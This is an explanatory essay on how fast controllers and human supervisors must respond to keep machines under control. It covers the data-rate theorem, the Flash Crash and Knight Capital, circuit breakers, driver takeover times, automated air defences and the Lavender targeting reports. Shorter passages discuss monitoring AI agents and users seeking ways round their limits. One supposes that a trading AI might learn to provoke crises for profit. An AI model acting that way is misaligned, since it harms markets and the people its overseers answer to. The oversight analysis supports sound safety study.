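*Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti, 2019) describes a test of the theorem on an 18-centimetre sheet of plywood that two small propellers held upright. The sheet's tilt doubled about every 0.095 seconds, so the controller needed 10.56 bits of information a second, roughly what a fast typist produces. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate had drifted too far from the truth, so the absence of a message indicated that the estimate was still good enough. With a delay of at most 6 milliseconds, the messages carried only 8.66 bits a second, and their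 timing supplied the rest. When the delay could reach 15 milliseconds, the timing was less informative, so the sensor had to send messages more often and use 7 bits for each instead of 1.

An alarm that stays silent can inform a human supervisor in the same way, so she doesn't have to watch everything all the time. But this works only if the alarm is prompt and measures the right thing. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same minimum applies to the measurements themselves. If the sensors capture too little information about an unstable process, nothing done afterwards can make up for it, so an expert reading an uninformative log can do no better than a beginner.

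The theorem is exact only for linear systems. Many other systems behave almost linearly near a balance point, and the same sum applies there. However, *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) cautions that the threshold does not automatically hold for a nonlinear system such as a walking robot. The paper notes that a machine can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault. The theorem concerns how much information is needed to keep a process near its target, not whether the target is right.

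### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, had described a related limit in 1956. The data-rate theorem is about keeping up with growing errors, whereas Ashby's law of requisite variety is about having enough different responses. If each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, then:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

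A supervisor who faces 64 kinds of fault and has 4 responses can reduce the possible outcomes to 16 at best. She would need 64 responses to bring about the same good outcome every time. The faults carry 6 bits of variation and her responses can remove 2, which leaves at least 4. If she can only approve or refuse, she can remove at most 1 bit.

An off switch deals with every fault with a single response. This doesn't break Ashby's law, because the law's condition isn't met when every fault leads to the same outcome, a stopped machine. Stopping is usually acceptable for a lathe but not for an aircraft in flight, so the pilot needs a separate procedure for each kind of failure. A supervisor with few responses is therefore much safer if the machine has at least one state in which it can do no harm.

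### Wallace's application to AI

Rodrick Wallace, of the New York State Psychiatric Institute, has tried to extend the data-rate theorem to thinking itself. He regards many kinds of cognition as inherently unstable, meaning that they go wrong unless something constantly regulates them. *On the Inherent Instability of Biocognition*, which he wrote with two colleagues, gives the example of driving a fast car at night along a twisting road full of potholes. In a later preprint, he says that machine intelligence and institutions also need a minimum flow of regulating information.

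*How AI founders on adversarial landscapes of fog and friction* (Wallace, 2022) applies this approach to AI in critical real-time systems. In Wallace's model, performance depends on how fast information moves within the system, how fast it arrives from outside and what material resources are available. He concludes that such systems can fail abruptly and disputes the claim that engineers can easily fix the instabilities of deep learning.

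This result is much weaker than the theorem it builds on. For a sheet of plywood, engineers can measure the doubling time and calculate the number of bits. There is no agreed way to measure the doubling time of an AI system's errors, and many of those errors may not grow at all. Some of the theory's terms are also unclear. In an open peer review of the paper on biocognition, Tseng asked what "entropy" meant in the framework and whether it measured channel capacity. Wallace's work is best read as a hypothesis that AI systems have such thresholds, with no estimate yet of where they lie.

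### Sandberg's cybernetic gaps

A controller must react at a certain minimum speed, and it loses control if it is even slightly slower. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper on the effects of faster computing, Sandberg calls crossing such a threshold a cybernetic feedback shift. Planning a car journey takes a person minutes, so navigation systems became useful once computers could do it that quickly, and further gains in speed mattered less. In Japan, earthquake detectors can stop trains before the shaking arrives. The same warning a minute later might be worthless.

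Conversely, a controller may suddenly become "worse than useless" if the process speeds up and the controller does not, because it is then correcting errors that no longer exist. If both speed up equally, nothing changes, because only the ratio of delay to doubling time matters in the formulas above.

Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for the difference in speed between a computation and whatever controls it, and "ethical gap" for the difference in speed between the computation and the human world whose goals it should serve. Such gaps existed before computers. An empire could not hold a province if rebels could raise an army before the capital heard of the revolt and sent troops. Empires dealt with this by giving power to local governors, who could respond faster but might rebel themselves.

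Sandberg argues that societies stay governable by working in layers, with slow constitutions above faster laws and policies. If one layer becomes too fast for the one above it to follow, the higher layer loses meaningful control, even if it keeps its formal powers. He suggests that this contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial instruments. His paper is conceptual and he does not measure these gaps in speed, but a regulator could in principle measure one by comparing how long a harm takes to double with how long her office takes to act.

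### Limits set in advance

For centuries, people have controlled machines faster than themselves by setting in advance how the machines will respond. In a steam engine's centrifugal governor, two spinning balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. The owner chooses a speed once and the governor maintains it. A car's airbag unit determines whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, before the driver has detected it. Nobody supervises this as it happens. Engineers chose years earlier which sensor readings should set off the airbag.

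This is a strong reply, because the limits on delay and data rate apply to whatever stabilises the process, which need not be a person. The governor responds to the engine almost at once, without needing messages from the owner. Once the engine is stable, the owner only has to change its speed now and then, and ten bits a second is ample for that. Helix, the humanoid robot system, works in the same way, with a slow planner and a fast controller. So a supervisor may still be able to control a machine that acts a million times faster than she does.

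Designers can set such limits only if they can describe the danger beforehand. A boiler's safety valve can rely on pressure alone. Sandberg points out that a cut-out needs a trigger that is present whenever there is danger and absent otherwise, or it will miss real dangers and raise false alarms. Market circuit breakers, for example, stop the events their designers described but may let others through, which creates a false sense of security.

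Dangerous actions by an AI agent are often hard to tell from harmless ones. An agent that pays a fraudster takes the same steps as one that pays a bill, so a simple rule about payments can't block one and allow the other. But a cap on total payments would limit the loss even if nobody recognised the fraud. Developers can also have a second AI system judge each action before it takes effect, as Anthropic does. Such a monitor can catch dangers that nobody could write a rule for, but the supervisor then has to rely on a judgement she has no time to check. Sandberg treats this as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of making sure that someone acting on your behalf does what you want.

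Limits must also stay suitable for as long as it takes to revise them. The physics of a steam engine doesn't change from year to year, but an AI agent may get new tools and new users within weeks, and some of those users will look for ways around its limits. If the limits go out of date in a week and the committee that revises them meets once a month, the supervisor is again too slow.

Even careful designers will set some limits wrongly, so it matters whether they can repair the damage. If an agent moves files to the wrong folder, its owner can put them back and tighten the rule. If it publishes a secret, tightening the rule can protect other secrets but can't make that one private again. The owner could let the agent do reversible things freely and make it wait for approval before anything irreversible. This greatly reduces the number of requests, but it works only if somebody can tell which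 actions are irreversible and the situation doesn't change while the agent waits. Sandberg warns that waiting in a dangerous situation can be worse than taking a risk to get out of it.

When there is some time to act but not enough to deliberate, people can use plans they prepared in advance and can start quickly, which Sandberg calls "cached" actions. A hospital that has rehearsed eight emergency plans needs only 3 bits of information to choose one, whereas working out a new plan could take hours. The plans help only in emergencies that resemble the ones people prepared for.

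If nobody can write adequate limits or plans, the remaining option is to slow the machine down, for example by requiring a delay between its actions. The owner may then lose business to competitors who accept the risk.

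## When automated traders react to one another

Financial markets provide the best measurements of machines reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Exchanges record every trade, often to the thousandth of a second or better, and thousands of programs respond to the same prices. The fastest programs belong to high-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. An exchange's list of offers to buy and sell is called the order book. A market is liquid if its order book has enough offers near the current price that a large trade hardly changes that price.

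### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, amid worries about Greek government debt. The Dow Jones index then dropped 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next 15, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012). That September, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

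It began with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in shares. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas one of similar size earlier in the year had taken more than five hours.

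The program sold more when volume was high, on the assumption that the market could then absorb more sales. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% target means selling 900. If fast traders resell what they have just bought and volume reaches 50,000, the target becomes 4,500, even if no new investor wants to buy.

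High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and soon wanted to sell them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, while their total trading came to about 140,000, a third of the market's volume. The E-mini's price fell 3% in those minutes, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, an account by the industry association SIFMA. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

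In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Offers to buy in the order book had fallen to about 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's number. Duffy (2010), executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the US Senate that sales of 1,100 contracts in the last half-second pushed the price down 12.75 points. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell widened to 26 times its usual size for less than a millisecond.

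At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't match them. When trading resumed, buyers were offering 1,056.50, and the price then rose by more than 40 points, according to CME Group. An SEC (2010) presentation also dates the start of the rebound to the pause. Five seconds is about 23 times as long as a person needs to click a mouse, but hardly long enough to find out why a market is collapsing. The pause could still work because it interrupted a cycle in which each sale lowered the price and set off more sales.

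Many shares kept falling. Firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after large price changes, and their staff then had to decide whether it was safe to resume. Some orders could be matched only with placeholder offers, which nobody had expected to be accepted. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54 p.m., and a few other shares traded at $100,000. By 3 p.m. most prices were back near their earlier levels. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those before the fall.

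### The dispute over the cause

Nanex, a market data company, disputed that the mutual fund had started the crash. According to Golub and colleagues' summary of its analysis, the fund's program waited for buyers to accept its offers and made most of its sales after the market had reached its low. Nanex blamed a flood of price quotations and delays in traders' data. The regulators' figures support Nanex's account of the timing, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. But even if the program waited for buyers, those 35,000 contracts used up demand that other sellers needed.

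*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The version published in 2017 reports that these traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices fell. This suggests that trading patterns that were harmless on an ordinary day could make a crash worse when there were few buyers, even if no program malfunctioned.

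In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that other traders mistake them for real supply or demand. On the day of the crash, Sarao's program kept up to $200 million of sell orders just above the market price and changed them more than 19,000 times. At times these orders made up more than a fifth of all offers to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

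Sarao's guilty plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash. He had used the same method on many other days without causing one, and he switched the program off about five minutes before the low. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. They found that the fund's sale, executed as it was when traders were already nervous, was enough to cause it. Sarao may have weakened the market, but the evidence for the fund's role is stronger.

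### Crashes that last less than a second

Much smaller crashes happen nearly every day. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 12 per trading day. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in which the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up. A spike was an equivalent rise. Some of these events lasted only 25 milliseconds. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

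Johnson and colleagues then compared the sizes of events of different durations. The sizes of events lasting longer than a second fitted a power law, the usual pattern in markets, in which large changes are rarer than small ones by a fixed mathematical rule. The fit broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They interpreted this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. They noted that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

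Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders look at the last m price movements and choose among 2^(m+1) strategies. Very fast programs must be simple, so m is small and many programs share each strategy. With 1,000 traders and m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, or about 62 traders for each, and the typical price fluctuation in the model is between 144 and 204 units. With m = 12, there are 8,192 strategies, so few traders share one and the fluctuation falls to about 30. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson called groups of programs that crowd into the same strategy "cyber mobs".

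Golub and colleagues found a simpler cause for most of the 5,140 events they examined from four volatile months, tracing 68% to intermarket sweep orders. American rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a trader who takes all of those may send the rest of a large order to one exchange and use up all its offers, even if other exchanges have better ones further down their books. On 7 October 2008, for example, a burst of 58 trades, all but the first marked as sweep orders, cut Goldman Sachs' share price by 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds. The price recovered immediately.

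Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested whether the events needed many programs reacting to one another. They found 5,529 events among the shares in the S&P 500 in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%, and in over 40% a single order moved it far enough to meet the 0.8% criterion. Either a person or a program could have sent such an order. Goldman Sachs, whose order book had many gaps, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple, whose order book was much fuller, had nine. However, the data recorded times only to the second.

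The most recent data also point to thin order books. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events occurred on 28 January, nearly all in American Airlines shares, as investors who had bet on lower prices rushed to buy shares back. Events clustered around the market's opening and closing, when traders withdraw many orders, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before they occurred. Large price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. Henrichs and colleagues therefore think a shortage of liquidity is a more likely cause than a chain reaction among programs, though they lacked the full order books needed to confirm this.

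The change in the size pattern is therefore weak evidence for an all-machine market. Johnson and colleagues had no data on who traded, and the match with the chess figure may be a coincidence. They explained the longer threshold for spikes only after finding it, suggesting that traders feel less urgency about rising prices. They are still right that nobody can intervene in a crash that lasts 25 milliseconds, whatever its cause. Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of prices had fully recovered after 100 trades.

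### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

People at Knight Capital, a large American broker, had far longer to act and still couldn't stop the losses. The SEC described what happened in an October 2013 order that fined the company $12 million. Knight had written new software for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was to launch on 1 August 2012. A technician missed one of the company's eight order-routing servers when copying the software to them, and nobody checked his work.

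The eighth server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Programmers had also moved the counter that used to stop Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough, so it would now keep trading. When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders activated Power Peg. Knight's system turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second.

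Knight's staff knew that something was wrong but not which system was causing it. From about 8 a.m. an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The staff then guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers began to run Power Peg too, which increased the losses.

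In 45 minutes, Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, about $170,000 a second, and investors had to rescue it within days. Faster reactions would have helped little, because the staff didn't know what was wrong and their attempted fix did harm. Stopping all trading wouldn't have required knowing the cause, but Knight had no automatic limit to trigger a stop.

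### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price change. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" that give markets time to restore order. Regulators introduced breakers for individual American shares in June 2010 and began replacing them with price bands in 2013. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If trading stays at a limit for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes.

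The strongest evidence for circuit breakers is the E-mini's recovery after its five-second pause, although one event can't show what would have happened without the pause. The same afternoon also provides evidence against using them on only one exchange. CME Group pointed out that after the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in three large companies, including Accenture, orders went to less liquid exchanges, where prices kept falling while the E-mini was rising. The finance institute IFM (2011) adds that the E-mini's pause itself broke the link between futures and shares. CME's later breaker, Velocity Logic, also pauses trading in related options, according to CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic*.

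Coordinated breakers can fail as well. On 24 August 2015 the E-mini fell 5% before the stock market opened, and its exchange paused it from 9:25 to 9:30, according to an SEC note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Price bands then halted trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times that day. Halting shares made the funds that owned them harder to value. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that closed its stock market after a 7% fall. The breaker closed the market twice in four days, apparently because traders hurried to sell before it took effect, and the authorities suspended it.

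A circuit breaker also can't reverse a fall when investors have good reason to sell. On four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halted all American share trading for 15 minutes. On three of those days the index closed even lower, as many people still chose to sell after having time to think.

Circuit breakers, like other limits set in advance, can miss dangers that their designers did not describe. Excluding very cheap shares, the average event that Golub and colleagues studied was a price change of 2.45%, which would fit inside a 5% band. Knight spread its trades over 154 stocks and contributed to price changes of more than 5% in about half of them. A breaker that monitored each price separately could miss much of the damage, because the danger lay in Knight's total position. Tighter bands would catch more events but also interrupt more ordinary trading.

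### Limits before the trade and kill switches

A limit on each order can stop a mistake before it reaches the market. CME's exchange attaches a price limit to every order that has none, according to Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade*. This check happens within the time an order takes to complete, which is less than one millisecond. Since 2011 an SEC rule has also required brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits on credit or capital. The rule alone was not enough, since Knight broke it and became the first company the SEC punished for doing so.

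A mistake at the bank Citigroup in May 2022 shows how much such limits can do. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program designed to sell it over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. He had received 711 warnings, but they did not stop him. They appeared in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and he could dismiss it without reading the rest.

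A kill switch cancels a company's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Pressing one in the first minutes would probably have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars. But a kill switch leaves the company holding whatever it has already bought. And if many firms used theirs at once, they would remove buyers from a falling market, much as the pauses did on 6 May 2010.

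### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Other remedies make extreme speed less profitable. IEX, which became an American exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. Suppose an investor has asked IEX to buy at the going market price, and that price falls on another exchange. Without the delay, a fast trader could sell to her at the old, higher price before IEX updated her order. The delay gives IEX time to receive the new price and update the order first. It is too short for people to intervene, since a mouse click takes about 600 times as long.

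The effect of a delay depends on its design. TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced one in 2015 that some traders could avoid. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that fast firms used the delay to withdraw their offers when they saw a large order arriving elsewhere, which raised costs for other investors.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and match them at one price. In continuous trading, someone who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than her rivals can win every race to react to news. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, her speed would help only with news that arrived in the last 0.1 milliseconds of an interval, or one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, she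 and her rivals would have to compete on price.

Their evidence is that faster technology had not removed the profits from speed. When the price of the E-mini moved away from that of a fund tracking the same index, traders could profit from the difference. These opportunities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit on each stayed about the same. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill found about one race a minute for each large British share, usually decided by 5 to 10 microseconds. They estimated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

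These figures measure only the cost of the races, so they don't show how safe batch auctions would be. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until 2020, then switched to continuous trading. Auctions every tenth of a second would also have done little to limit the damage from the mutual fund's program in 2010, because that damage took several minutes and depended on a faulty rule about volume.

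### Language models as traders

The fund's program followed one rule and ignored the price. A language model could detect the falling price, read the news and wait. But it would be too slow to compete with high-frequency traders' programs, so it is more likely to take minutes or days to choose trades and leave simpler programs to execute them.

Regulators worry mainly that many models would trade the same way. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025), in *Financial Stability in Focus*, warned that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. A high-frequency trader's program responds to a few numbers, whereas a language model can also react to a speech or a rumour, so copies of one model could sell unrelated assets because of the same mistake. The committee also said that a trading system might learn that crises are profitable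 and act to make them more likely, without anyone intending it.

Early experiments give less reason to worry about herding. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory test in which each trader has some private information and can see what others did. Language models relied on their own information more than people did and followed the crowd less. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, they followed the crowd where that was the best strategy. The test did not include a live market in which thousands of copies of a model move the price they all read.

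Limits on an order's size or price work for language models too, but supervisors find it harder to predict how such a model will behave, because its decisions depend on text that nobody has written yet. Regulators also need to know which firms use which models. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, reported in October 2025 that most of those authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use in finance.

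## When people have seconds to decide

An exchange can cancel bad trades after a market crash, but nobody can call back a missile or undo a collision. Drivers and soldiers often have formal control over machines in situations that give them only seconds to decide, although a considered judgement takes minutes. How much control they have in practice depends on how much time they have compared with how much they need, and on whether the danger itself sets the deadline or somebody chose how fast to work.

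### Taking back the wheel

Some automated cars drive themselves in certain conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Takeover time runs from that signal, or from the start of the danger if there is no signal, to the driver's first deliberate response, such as braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies and found an average of 2.7 seconds, about 12 times as long as a mouse click. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20.

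Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them with sound or vibration. They responded later if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. Age made no consistent difference. When average response times were longer, they also varied more between drivers, so anything that slows typical drivers probably slows the slowest ones by much more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that averages hide these long individual times and that the drivers who crash are the outliers.

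Drivers can take much longer to resume control when they are in no hurry. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers to take over on a motorway with no danger ahead, and the drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds. Takeover time therefore depends partly on motivation, and an average from emergencies is a poor guide to how soon a driver will respond to a request that isn't urgent.

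The hardest case is a silent failure, in which the automation stops working properly without warning. The driver has to notice the fault before she can respond, and she may have stopped watching because the car had been driving well. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of the research, lists silent failures among the main influences on takeover time, along with handheld tasks and the time the driver has available.

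Drivers also don't regain full control as soon as they touch the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control. A driver can therefore take over quickly and still steer badly, and Zhang and colleagues measured only how quickly drivers took over.

UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve automated lane-keeping systems, gives drivers more than the 2.7 seconds they need on average to take over. It took effect in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020) for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). The car must keep driving after it asks the driver to take over, and must make the warning stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after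 10 seconds, the car may begin to stop by itself. At 130 kilometres an hour, it covers 98 metres in 2.7 seconds and 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking gently to a halt, at 4 metres per second squared, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres.

Ten seconds would not be enough for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study, or for most people to regain steady steering. But the regulation doesn't depend on the driver taking over in time. The car must handle the situation if she doesn't, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, including during the 10-second warning.

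In March 2018, an Uber test car without such a fallback killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had added a one-second delay before braking to prevent false alarms. Uber relied on a human operator to intervene in emergencies, but the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is less time than a person needs to click a mouse in response. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

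### Why air defences fire automatically

The time a ship's crew has to respond to a missile depends on how far away the ship's radar can detect it and how fast it flies. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it beyond that distance. The missile arrives 93 seconds later if it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and 28 seconds later if it flies at 1,000 metres a second.

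Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, is the last line of defence. It fires up to 75 rounds a second but is effective only within about 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile crosses in 5 seconds and the faster one in 1.5. Phalanx therefore has a mode in which it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming objects by itself. The crew decides when to switch this mode on, and can switch it off.

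Leaving an automated weapon off can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun on standby, so it had no chance of stopping the missiles, though it might have missed them anyway.

Many missiles arriving together put an operator under the same time pressure as fast ones. In a saturation attack, the enemy sends more missiles at once than the defenders can handle. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to judge each one, she can judge only 6. Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has an automatic mode mainly for this reason. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches interceptors at whatever it classifies as a threat unless the operator stops it.

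### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The jet appeared to be heading for the battery, and the computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The computer's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked some of the codes needed to read such signals. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so it had no direct link to the wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to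 react quickly and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after computers misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, writes that an officer ordered the launchers to be "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. But the system was in automatic mode, so making them ready was enough to let it fire.

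In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic, that its operators had learned to trust the software, and that they needed more control over it. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms for those nine missiles, enough to make an alarm unreliable.

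The nine missiles are also the best argument for the automatic mode, because Patriot engaged them successfully. Soldiers and civilians below might have died if the operators had waited for certainty. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was not under saturation attack. They had a minute to decide, and that deadline depended on a classification they could not check from the information on their screens.

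People can also make bad decisions when they have a few minutes. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The ship's computers correctly recorded that it was climbing, but crew members told him it was descending towards the ship. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had been warned that Iranian fighters might attack. An automatic system might have used the correct altitude data, but it too could have mistaken the airliner for a threat.

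### The Pentagon's exception for urgent attacks

Directive 3000.09 has been the US military's main policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In 2021 an army colonel working on defence against drones said that existing policy did require a person's approval for each shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says he was wrong.

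A Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It has always exempted certain defences that work under human supervision. The original text allowed these defences to select and attack targets other than people in order to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases or vehicles with people in them.

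The 2023 version keeps this exemption but restricts it to "materiel" targets, meaning objects such as missiles and drones. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the new version also exempts supervised systems that defend the military's own drones and robotic vehicles. The usual argument for automatic defence is that it saves people who would die while an operator was deciding. That argument is weaker for a robot with nobody on board, because the military might lose only the robot by waiting, unless people nearby depend on it.

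Supporters of autonomy place the important human judgement earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to deploy a weapon. An essay on the military affairs site War on the Rocks makes this case, arguing that talk of people "in the loop" suggests continuous oversight, which even many conventional weapons lack once someone has fired them. This view fits Phalanx fairly well, because a captain who switches it on in open sea during an attack can predict what it will meet. Whoever set the rules for the Patriots of 2003 did not foresee how the computer would classify a Tornado on its way home, so the view fits that case less well.

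Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new directive repeats the old one's list of possible causes of failure, which includes coding errors, decoys, enemy interference and unexpected battlefield situations. An operator is supposed to catch the failures that planners missed, but the exemption applies to the attacks that leave her least time to do so. Her supervision can still help between attacks, when she can switch the system off or restrict it to certain directions or types of target.

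### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language sister publication Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza for assassination. They interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). According to the report, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.

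Officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source said people acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The report put the system's error rate at about 10%, based on a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held across the whole list, it would contain about 3,700 mistakes.

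An adult reads about 79 words in 20 seconds, enough for a short summary but not for a file of phone records, messages and photographs. The check the source described would miss most of the mistakes even if every officer did it perfectly. It would catch a woman on the list, but not a man who shared a militant's name or a policeman whose habits resembled a fighter's. In effect, the army had approved the system based on the sample, and the officer's 20-second check added little.

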